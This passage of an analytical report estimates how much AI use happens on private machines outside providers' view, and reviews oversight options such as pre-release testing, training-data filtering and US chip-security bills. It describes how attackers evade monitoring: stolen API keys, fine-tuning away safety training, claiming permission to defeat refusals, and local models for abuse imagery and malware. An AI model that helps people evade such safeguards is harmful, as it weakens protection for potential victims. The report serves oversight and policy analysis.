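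Forty tokens a second is a fair average speed. The most common models in the 2025 scan of exposed Ollama servers had 8 to 14 billion weights, which take up 4 to 7 GB at 4 bits each. With a model that size, a laptop that reads 150 GB a second from memory could write at most 21 to 38 tokens a second, and a gaming card that reads 450 GB a second could write at most 64 to 112.

With these middle values, personal computers generate about 3.3 million tokens a second. Providers generate about 1,270 million, using the newer world total and a ratio of eight to one, so the local share is 0.26%. The table shows how that share changes when only one input is varied.

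| Input | Low value | Middle value | High value | Local share at the low and high values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million | 0.13% and 0.52% |
| Generation a day | 4 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 0.07% and 1.0% |
| Tokens a second | 20 | 40 | 80 | 0.13% and 0.52% |
| Tokens providers read per token written | 3 | 8 | 25 | 0.12% and 0.75% |

If the errors in the four inputs are unrelated, the share is roughly 0.04% to 2%, which is a factor of about seven either side of the central estimate (the factor's logarithm is the square root of the sum of the inputs' squared logarithmic errors). Setting every input to its least or most favourable value for local use would widen the range to between under 0.01% and 11%, but four separate guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

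The estimate depends most on the guess about hours. A survey could improve that guess cheaply if programs such as Ollama and LM Studio showed users how many tokens they had generated that week. The next most important input is the providers' ratio of tokens read to tokens written. If agents keep raising that ratio, providers' totals will increasingly overstate how much their models write.

The share for capable models is harder to estimate. About a million people probably run a local model near the twelve-month cutoff. Assuming the same hours and speed, their models would generate about 0.4 million tokens a second, or 0.03% of what providers generate. But the providers' total includes hosted models of every kind, not only capable ones. Epoch AI points out that the size of the models behind providers' totals is unknown, and a search summary doesn't need a frontier model. The local share of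 capable use could be several times higher than 0.03%, especially if the people who run capable local models are also the heaviest users.

Built-in models on phones could generate about as much text as all these computers, though hardly any of the phones' output would come from a capable model. In the higher of the two scenarios for Google's Gemini Nano, phones handle 1.4 billion requests a day. If answers averaged 200 tokens, that would come to 3.2 million tokens a second.

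### Adding organisations' servers

The formula doesn't work for organisations, because one server may handle thousands of people's requests and nobody knows how many servers are in use. A better starting point is the share of organisations' language-model work that runs on-premises, which is probably below a tenth in North America and Europe.

Suppose organisations worldwide do between 2% and 10% of their AI work on-premises. The share of all AI use this represents depends on how much of the providers' traffic comes from organisations. In spring 2026, direct use of Google's models through its API made up about a fifth of the company's tokens, according to figures Thompson collected. Businesses also use AI through office software and coding tools, so their share of all providers' traffic could be as high as half. If organisations account for a fifth of providers' tokens and do 2% of their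 work on-premises, their servers produce about 0.4% of the world total. If they account for half and do 10% on-premises, the figure is about 5%.

AT&T's usage helps show what those percentages mean. The company sends about 11 billion tokens a day to open models, most of them probably hosted. If a thousand organisations each ran that much on their own servers, that would be about 1% of the roughly 1,000 trillion tokens the world processes every day. A thousand organisations using AI at that scale is a lot, but a much larger number of hospitals, banks and ministries, each using less, could reach the same total.

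Personal computers and organisations' servers together would then generate between 0.5% and 7% of all tokens. Organisations probably contribute several times as much as individuals. China's many DeepSeek servers could push the share towards the top of that range if they are busy, or leave it unchanged if they are mostly idle.

The range doesn't include self-hosting on rented chips, which could account for a lot of use. There is no good way to separate it from cloud customers' other activity in the published totals.

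Personal computers' share is even smaller when measured by computing power, because a typical local model uses fewer weights per token than a large hosted one.

### Why open models' market share is a different number

Studies of OpenRouter can't be used to estimate the share of AI use outside the providers, because they don't count models that people run locally. A November 2025 paper found that closed models accounted for about 80% of use on OpenRouter, but the other 20% went to open models that were also hosted.

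The 80% figure is also out of date. Exponential View found that the combined share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on OpenRouter fell from 72% to 33% in the year to mid-2026, according to The Business Engineer. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi gained most of that lost share. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports that by 26 July, Chinese models had led American ones on OpenRouter for 13 weeks in a row.

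Vercel, which hosts web applications, saw the same shift among customers of its gateway to AI models. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts open-weight models at 29% of the gateway's tokens in June, up from 11% in April. They accounted for less than 4% of spending, so a token from an open model cost, on average, at most about a tenth as much as one from a closed model. Prices that low weaken one of the main reasons to run a model at home, so the growth of hosted open models may be holding back local use.

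Both services are also small and unrepresentative. In late 2025, OpenRouter was handling just over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone had recently averaged 8.6 trillion, according to the venture capital firm a16z. Vercel's gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, around 0.1% of Exponential View's figure for the world total. Their users are the people most willing to compare models and switch. Azeem Azhar, who founded Exponential View, says in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* that the firms moving 90% of their work to open models are companies like Shopify, Airbnb and Coinbase, and that they are far ahead of ordinary large companies.

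Some open-model use on OpenRouter may not be outside the major providers, even in the wide sense, because OpenRouter may pass requests to the model developer's own API, such as DeepSeek's.

### Why half the world's AI chips aren't "outside"

Share of computing power is a second, imperfect substitute for share of use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, or 10% to 15% of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30%. The frontier labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. Epoch AI describes these figures as more tentative than its usual data.

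More than half of the total is left over, but uses other than private language models could account for nearly all of it. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power, and their frontier labs use only about half of that. The companies use much of the rest to choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show people, or to serve Google Cloud's customers. Outside Google and Meta, the remainder also supports smaller AI developers, companies that host open-weight models, and work on image, robotics and biology models. Cloud platforms also resell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which then run on other companies' chips. This use may account for up to 5% of the world total.

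The estimate covers only chips in data centres, so it excludes gaming PCs. It also includes chips that train models or run experiments, so a company could double its training without changing anyone's share of use.

Revenue is also a poor guide. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $100 billion a year, and Exponential View puts the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion, according to Epoch AI. The other half goes to other companies that sell AI. Someone who runs Qwen on a laptop pays nobody for the tokens, so revenue figures leave out that use.

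### Can the share fall while local use grows?

Suppose local models write 3 of every 100 tokens. Over the next year, providers' tokens grow tenfold, from 97 to 970, while local tokens grow threefold, from 3 to 9. The local share falls to about 0.9%, even though machines that no provider can see now produce three times as much text. After a second year at the same rates, the local share would be below 0.3% and local use would be nine times its original level.

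Epoch AI bases the tenfold growth rate on Google's token counts and Exponential View's totals. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes analyses of this type as informal and the views of their individual authors. Other evidence gives a wide range of growth rates. Exponential View's newer figure implies 14-fold growth, and ByteDance claims more than tenfold for Doubao. Google has grown more slowly. The Business Engineer puts its monthly total at 480 trillion tokens in May 2025, and The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply* puts it at 3.2 quadrillion a year later, a 6.7-fold increase. Google's model APIs went from 16 billion tokens a minute in April 2026 to 32 billion in October, which is equivalent to fourfold growth in a year. The October figure comes from AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last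 Quarter*.

Threefold growth in local use is an assumption, and it may be too low. Ollama's count of monthly users, which includes users of its cloud, doubled in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would quadruple in a year. If local users quadrupled and each generated twice as many tokens, local output would grow eightfold.

| Growth in providers' tokens over a year | Local share if local tokens grow threefold | Local share if local tokens grow eightfold |
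|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| 10 times | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 14 times | 0.7% | 1.7% |

*Every case starts from a local share of 3%.*

The share falls in five of the six cases. It rises only if providers grow as slowly as Google's API recently has and local use grows much faster than assumed. Doubao and the worldwide total have grown much faster than Google's API, so the share is more likely to fall than rise, but not by enough to be confident.

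Trends in computing power also favour the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs grew fourfold a year while the total tripled, their share would reach 40% after two and a half years. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and the trend can't continue for long because their share can't exceed 100%.

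A falling local share of tokens also doesn't necessarily mean that people are leaving local models. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's totals mostly reflect computing effort, since one of its reasoning models used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the version before it. Exponential View's report contrasts a coding conversation of about 3,400 tokens with a coding agent that uses 4.2 million on one task. Video adds even more tokens. If a programmer who asks a local model ten questions a day also starts giving a hosted agent one job a day, the local share of her tokens collapses even though she uses the local model as much as before.

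### What could raise the share?

**Providers could run short of capacity.** Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year, much more slowly than demand. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's latest generation of chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Running Kimi K2.6, those chips could have generated 20 billion tokens a second if every prompt were 8,000 tokens long, 6 billion at 25,000 tokens and 500 million at 128,000. Providers therefore had plenty of capacity for short requests but could run out if most customers switched to agents with long contexts.

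If providers did run out of capacity, their tokens couldn't keep growing tenfold unless they moved customers to smaller or more efficient models. If provider use then grew 3.4-fold in a year and local use grew threefold, a 3% local share would fall to 2.7%. A shortage by itself would therefore slow the fall in the local share, not reverse it. The share would rise only if people who couldn't get or afford enough hosted AI ran models themselves.

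There are signs of a shortage of computing capacity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in spring 2026 that demand was well above what the company could supply, and in the autumn Google was still adding capacity to keep up, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. The hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in mid-2025 to $2.40, according to The Business Engineer. In China, CAICT found that the average price of model services roughly doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026. Use still rose steeply, so the higher prices evidently didn't drive most customers away.

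Outside China, prices for many models fell. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that Anthropic had also announced cuts. It also described customers moving to cheaper, simpler models to control their spending. Epoch AI expects customers to respond to a shortage in the same way, with everyday users on small models and the largest models reserved for work that justifies a high price. Those small models would mostly still be hosted, so a provider could still see the customers using them.

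The memory shortage also keeps home machines expensive, and Azhar expects memory to be the tightest bottleneck in AI over the next five to ten years. People who already own a suitable machine would have good reason to use it more, but newcomers would face high prices everywhere.

**Local hardware gets cheaper, or people need less of it.** Cheaper machines are unlikely before late 2027. Better small models could increase local use sooner, because they would make computers people already own useful for running AI. If the owners of 20 million ordinary PCs with 32 GB of memory ran a 35-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model for 15 minutes a day at 20 tokens a second, they would add about 4 million tokens a second on average. That would more than double the estimate for personal computers, but the local share would still be only about 0.6%.

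**Agents run all day.** A machine that generates 40 tokens a second around the clock produces about 3.5 million tokens a day, 96 times as many as one that runs for 15 minutes. If 1% of the 8 million machines did this, their combined output would roughly double. If a tenth did, personal computers' share of all tokens would rise from 0.26% to about 2.7%, assuming that providers' output stayed the same. This is the most plausible way for local use to grow suddenly, because nobody would have to buy anything and slow hardware is more tolerable when an agent works overnight.

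Providers' output would grow too, though, since their customers are also adopting agents. On OpenRouter, the share of prompts that led a model to use a tool rose from about 5% to 15% in the first half of 2026. Hosted agents can also scale beyond the capacity of a home machine. Thompson lists one OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. At 25 tokens read for each one written, that is about 9,000 tokens of output a second, equal to the output of 220 home machines running nonstop.

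## Does a small unobserved share already matter for misuse?

A small unobserved share already matters for some harms. Models on private machines probably produce only about 2% of all AI text, but many offenders who make AI images of child sexual abuse avoid cloud services because they fear being traced. In cybercrime, most documented cases involve hosted models, but much of that evidence comes from the companies that host them.

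### Why the average can mislead

People who expect a ban or a visit from the police may choose local models far more often than others do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3% of all AI use is local, or 3 uses for every 97 elsewhere, and that misusers' odds of choosing a local model are twenty times other people's. Their odds would be 60 to 97, so 60 out of 157 cases of misuse, or about 38%, would be local. Providers would then see only about 62% of misuse, even though they see 97% of all use.

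Nobody has measured the multiplier of twenty, and it could be below one for misuse that requires the best models. The 3% may also be too high for this purpose, because organisations' servers probably account for most private use and few criminals have access to them. If we count only personal computers, whose share is about 0.26%, a multiplier of twenty gives 5% and a multiplier of a hundred gives 21%.

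Trends in overall use are a poor guide to trends in misuse, so a fall in the local share of use wouldn't necessarily lower the local share of misuse. If hosted use grew tenfold and local use threefold, the local share of use would fall from 3% to 0.9%, and a multiplier of twenty would put 16% of misuse on local machines. But if the extra hosted use all came from office workers with new agents, misusers' habits wouldn't have changed. The multiplier would rise to about 67, and 38% of misuse would still be local.

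### Offenders who avoid cloud services

The clearest evidence of this selection comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). The foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse material online, calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate such material. These models run locally, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation. The foundation's analysts have seen offenders advise one another against cloud-based models, and some forums ban members who use cloud-based models to generate this material. The offenders say they worry that a company could keep their data and trace them.

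Ordinary consumer computers are powerful enough to run open models and can do so offline. The foundation estimates that these models are several months behind commercial ones, but its analysts already find the open models' output highly realistic. Most of them generate images or video, so estimates of local use based on text tokens leave them out.

The Internet Watch Foundation's counts don't show how much of the material comes from local models. The foundation recorded 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more available in 2025, but that the total also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. Some offenders also use hosted tools, and the analysts have found abuse images on chatbot websites. The forums that ban cloud models are dark-web communities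 that particularly value anonymity, so their members may not be typical.

### Malware that calls a language model

In cybercrime, the best-known example of malware that uses an open-weight model was a research prototype. In August 2025, the security company ESET reported PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama to write malicious code as it ran. Nobody had publicly identified its author when The Hacker News (2025) covered the discovery, but according to the security company Cyberoo, it was an academic demonstration. PromptLock showed that a model small enough to run on a 16 GB graphics card could write malicious code during an attack, but not that criminals had used one this way.

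The LAMEHUG malware was part of a real attack. Ukraine's cyber response team found it in emails to government officials in July 2025. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, attributes it to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. But LAMEHUG depended on an outside company, Hugging Face, to run the models it used. Other malware, HONESTCUE, used Google's Gemini API. Google Cloud also found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial APIs.

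Of these four examples, only the prototype ran a model locally. Calling a hosted model has a practical advantage for malware, because even a 20-billion-parameter model takes up about 10 GB, which is a lot to put on a victim's computer without anyone noticing.

Attackers can more easily run a model on machines they control, and they appear increasingly interested in doing so. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes the security company Bitsight's study of 16 criminal forums. Between February and August 2026, mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply, and some remove the safety training themselves.

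But forum posts are weak evidence of use. Mentions of ransomware on the same forums fell by 49%, which Bitsight attributes partly to police takedowns and moves to closed channels. Help Net Security describes people running the open models on rented servers, where a compute provider would at least have an account to investigate. Some criminals don't run the models themselves. One reseller offered access to GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official API, so its customers had little financial reason to run their own copy.

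The scan of exposed Ollama servers by SentinelLABS and Censys gives a more direct view of self-hosted models. For roughly a quarter of the models they observed, the researchers could read the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm, such as fraud or hacking. That is about 2% of all the models observed, but the prompts of the other three-quarters are unknown. The researchers also found hundreds of models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed.

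A prompt that could enable harm doesn't prove that anyone caused harm. But criminals can use an exposed server without installing a model, and they don't need an account or hardware of their own.

### Why many misusers stay with hosted models

Some sophisticated attackers still use models whose providers can monitor them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and military drone suppliers. A state-backed group could presumably afford to run an open-weight model, so it must have had reasons not to rely on one.

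**Better models.** One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. He would have had little reason to try if a model he could download had been just as useful to him. People also buy what they believe is cheap access to Claude from unofficial resellers, at least one of which secretly sent their requests to a different model.

**Convenience.** Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Eighty percent of the people behind them had misused Claude Code, which doesn't require the hardware and upkeep of self-hosting.

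**Stolen accounts.** An attacker who steals another customer's API key can use a strong model for free under that customer's identity. Anthropic describes an activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals have started to sell tools built to run on stolen keys. Help Net Security describes one whose seller hosts no model and whose buyers supply stolen keys from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

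A stolen account therefore offers some of the anonymity of a local model without the drop in capability. The provider can still read the requests and cancel the key, but it may have trouble identifying who used the account.

Misusers have less reason to leave a service if its safeguards are weak. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that Cisco's security research group, Talos, recovered from attackers' computers. Most of the attackers got the model to help simply by claiming they had permission. One switched to an uncensored model after a refusal and finished the task. If providers get better at refusing such requests, more attackers may make the same switch.

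### Who reports misuse, and what they can't see

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, concludes in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. Its examples include reports by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI about criminals, some of whom used the companies' own products. But providers can't report misuse of models they don't serve. For example, all 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues were Claude accounts, because those are the only accounts Anthropic can ban. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid providers' monitoring.

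The public record could greatly understate the local share of misuse. Suppose, again as an invented example, that 38 of every 100 cases of misuse are local. If providers detect and publish 10% of the other 62, and outsiders uncover 1% of the local cases, the public record will contain about six hosted cases for every 0.4 local ones. Local cases would then make up about 6% of documented misuse, compared with 38% of all misuse.

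Reports from other sources also have gaps. Talos collected its logs from computers running programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which usually connect to cloud models, so it was bound to find mostly cloud use. The scan of exposed servers had the opposite bias, because it could find only self-hosted models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Gemini with Google's own research and the work of Mandiant, its incident response business. Incident investigators can see what an attacker did inside a victim's network, but they often can't tell whether the attacker used a model or where it ran.

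The published cases therefore can't show what fraction of misuse involves locally run models. Anthropic keeps finding spies and organised criminals among its users, which suggests that serious attackers haven't yet abandoned hosted models. But a large minority of misuse could still be local and uncounted.

### Which harms need more than a modest local model?

A consumer computer is already enough to generate abusive images, and probably enough to write most scam messages and propaganda. One commercial influence operation that Anthropic disrupted had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. If they averaged 750 words, or 1,000 tokens, a home machine that writes 40 tokens a second could have produced them all in less than three days. A small model might write some of the operation's roughly 20 languages badly, but the operation's bigger problem was that most of its articles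 attracted little attention from real readers.

Simple malicious code falls somewhere in between. About 67% of the banned users Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude to develop malware, and PromptLock suggests that a small model could do at least part of this work. But malware ranges from short scripts to sophisticated spyware, so the 67% doesn't show how many of these people could have built theirs with a weaker model.

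Long intrusions into several networks seem to need much more. Some attackers in Anthropic's report ran groups of agents against many victims at once for hours or days, and small models do especially badly as agents. Only 54 of the 832 banned users had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but Anthropic scored them as a greater risk on average than the rest. It is unclear how many machines attackers would need for such a campaign if they hosted the model themselves.

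But these intrusions didn't require the best models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and the attackers used the less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. This matters because open-weight models are only about half a year behind in cyber ability. The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 predated Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.5 in AISI's tests on simulated networks. An open-weight model at least as capable as the one those attackers used was therefore probably available within nine months. The Firefox attacks that Epoch AI reported in October 2026 suggest that GLM-5.3 can also do serious offensive work.

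Models like these need a server or a very expensive desktop, which rules out many individuals but not a state or a successful criminal group. For such attackers, the main reasons to stay with a hosted model are that it is still better and that stolen access can be free.

Weapons are harder to assess because most of the evidence comes from tests. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran open-weight models on tasks that simulated intelligence work and weapons development. The models did worse than the leading closed models but often still reached a level the team found concerning. For biological weapons, the ability of the best downloadable model matters more than how many people use it, because one person with a sufficiently capable local model might cause a catastrophe even if nearly all would-be attackers stayed with hosted models.

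## What can oversight rely on where no provider sees the use?

Very little that exists today can oversee a model while it runs on a person's own machine, so oversight has to act mostly before anyone downloads the weights, or later, when someone tries to cause harm. Testing before release and better protection for likely targets look like the most useful substitutes for a provider's monitoring. Controls on chips could eventually do more, but the ones now before the US Congress would probably not cover the machines most individuals use.

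| Substitute | Whom it reaches | How ready it is | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers who agree or are obliged to test | In use, mostly voluntary | Delay, and no way to recall the weights if the tests missed something |
| Removing dangerous training data | Everyone who uses the model | In use | Loses harmless knowledge too, and retraining can undo it |
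| Controls at download sites | People who use the main sites | Partly in use | Existing copies keep circulating |
| Chip location checks | Foreign owners of data-centre chips | Close to becoming US law | Don't show what a chip is running |
| Usage limits built into chips | Buyers of future chips | In development | Surveillance, and years of waiting for old chips to wear out |
| Law and audits | Organisations and people whom investigators can identify | Available now | Often act after the harm |
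| Protecting targets | Attackers, whichever model they use | Available but uneven | Slow and expensive for old systems |

### Testing before the weights are public

A developer can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

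Users can change a model after its release, so testing it only in the form in which it will be released isn't enough. Casper and colleagues therefore want evaluators to tamper with the model, for example by training it further on harmful material, and then measure what it can do. The results are equally useful whether the model runs on a laptop or in a data centre, but they can go out of date, because someone may find a better way to modify the model two years later, when the developer no longer controls it.

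Staged release reduces the risk of wrongly publishing a model's weights. A developer might offer the model only through an API for three months, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. The delay hurts researchers and businesses that want the weights, and three months is a long time when the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only four to seven months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered version, in which how open a model may be depends on how safe the developer has shown it to be and on the risks of the context.

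The methods are further along than the obligations to use them. In *Can open weight models ever be safe*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that developers decide alone whether to release weights, without shared standards. The US government started a voluntary safety review of AI models in 2026, but *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that it apparently excludes open-weight ones. That would leave out the Chinese models many US companies use and American ones from Meta and others. The EU's duties for models that pose systemic risk do apply to open-weight models.

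### Can a safeguard survive modification?

People who have a model's weights can remove many of its safeguards. They can leave out a filter the developer supplied to run alongside it, and they can train the model further (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing requests. Hugging Face hosts thousands of model versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that burdensome.

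Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because the model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that this made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best post-training methods did.

A newer experiment, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), adds a second step to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with up to 1.03 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first removed the 20% of the training text that was most medical. During training on the rest, after every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then simulated an attack by measuring how much medical text they had to fine-tune each model on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

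| Safeguard on the largest model | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Compared with removing documents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| The same, plus "unlearning" after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Removing individual medical words | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Removing documents, plus suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

The suppressed model predicted general text almost as well as an unfiltered one. The advantage of suppression over removing documents alone grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model to twenty in the largest.

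Despite the twentyfold increase, undoing the safeguard in the largest model took only about 0.01% as much text as the roughly 20 billion tokens used to train it. Fine-tuning needs roughly six calculations per weight for each token, or 1.3 × 10^16 in total, which a gaming card running at 200 trillion calculations a second could finish in little more than a minute. The attack didn't fully restore the model's medical ability. Even after further fine-tuning, the attacked model did worse on medical questions than the model with only the documents removed. It is unknown whether the method works on models hundreds of times larger.

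Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, got a less encouraging result with models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they removed viral proteins from the training data, which weakened the models' performance on viral proteins and barely affected the rest of their performance. But fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance for about $80 of rented computing time, even in the largest model they tested.

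Data may cost an attacker more than computing time. In both experiments, the researchers already had the data they needed for fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that an attacker without it might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. That would stop many individuals, but it would be less effective at keeping a dangerous ability from spreading, since one person who restored it could upload the modified model for others.

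Casper and colleagues find filtering promising for whole fields of science, but less so for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. They cite one attempt on gpt-oss that had no useful effect. Filtering is especially hard for cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

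### Download sites and the copies they can't reach

Most people download model weights from a few websites. Hugging Face is the best known, and Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company. Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, and Ollama has its own library. These sites can make people log in before downloading and can take models down.

Such controls cost little, and they would probably work best against modified versions, because many people who want an uncensored model rely on someone else to make one. Hugging Face still hosts thousands of uncensored versions, which suggests that it doesn't delete models just because their safeguards have been removed. Nvidia also has little commercial reason to be stricter, since it sells the chips that run these models.

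A site that hosts a model loses most of its control over it once people have copies. A model small enough to run on a gaming card takes up about 18 GB, which fits on a USB stick and downloads in 24 minutes over a 100-megabit connection. Even Kimi K2.6, at 500 GB, would take only about 11 hours. If a site removed a model after 100,000 people had downloaded it, and one in a thousand of them were willing to share it, there would still be 100 sources, and each new downloader could become another.

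Removal can still slow a model's spread if it comes early, and it stops people from finding a dangerous model by accident. Download records could also help investigators who already have a suspect. But a site's records cover only downloads from that site, not how people use the model afterwards, so its operators can't use them to tell a security researcher from a criminal.

### What US chip-security law would cover

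The Chip Security Act is a US bill to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China and other restricted destinations. By late 2026, it was close to becoming law but hadn't passed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, and that the last committee chairman who needed to approve it had done so. Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century.

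Under the bill, the Commerce Department would require a way to check whether someone has diverted an exported chip. A June version of the text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), lists several options, including inspections, statements from a trusted company and location checks by "ping", in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 750 km from the server.

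The chip industry's technical objections have weakened. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip makers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia later announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips' location, Eastland reports.

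Any requirement would take time to come into force. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, compares two drafts of the bill in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and finds that the deadline for the first checks moved from 180 days to a year after the bill becomes law. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years.

Even a perfect location check would do little about private use, because it shows where a chip is, not what it is running. Huizenga's version also excludes chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. If the final text keeps these exclusions, both would exempt the chip in an American gaming PC. His version states that nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Department to require a "kill switch".

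### Why the thresholds leave out home computers

The data-centre exclusion is common in this kind of legislation. The GAIN AI Act, a bill published by the Senate Banking Committee that would have given US buyers priority for advanced chips, had almost the same exclusion. Brian Mast, the Republican who sponsored a related bill on chip exports, explained the reasoning in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). He said Nvidia could sell as many chips as it liked if they were only for video games, but he was concerned with the future of warfare.

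There are also practical reasons not to track gaming cards. Training a leading model takes thousands of fast chips with fast connections between them, and gaming cards are poorly suited to that. Shops sell them by the million to people who mostly want to play games, so tracking them would cost a lot and reveal little. But a rule based on how a company markets a chip may not account for what the chip can run. Apple doesn't market the Mac Studio for data centres either, and the 512 GB version can hold Kimi K2.6.

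Rules about large clusters of chips miss private use by an even wider margin. President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^20 calculations a second for a cluster. An H100 performs about 10^15 a second, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty with a far lower threshold. Governments would have to monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips (about 80 fast gaming cards). This would exempt nearly every home. It would also exempt many offices, because a server with eight H100s has enough memory to run Kimi K2.6 for a whole organisation. Even this strict limit would therefore allow private use of some of the best open-weight models.

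Chip controls might still affect private use indirectly. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and other measures in the same defence package target the chips those companies train on. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and would try to stop Chinese firms from using such chips remotely in other countries. According to Eastland, a new Commerce Department rule takes a first step towards keeping Chinese firms off clusters large enough to train advanced models. If these measures slowed Chinese developers, the models people could download a year or two later might be weaker, though earlier restrictions didn't stop those developers from releasing R1, Kimi and GLM.

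### Would restricting weights push the risk elsewhere?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes expects that if governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people will obtain AI through informal channels, countries without their own models will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and customers will move to providers outside Western rules. Gomes instead favours hardware controls, including chips that can prove what they are running and limits on workloads without such proof. An international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would support these controls.

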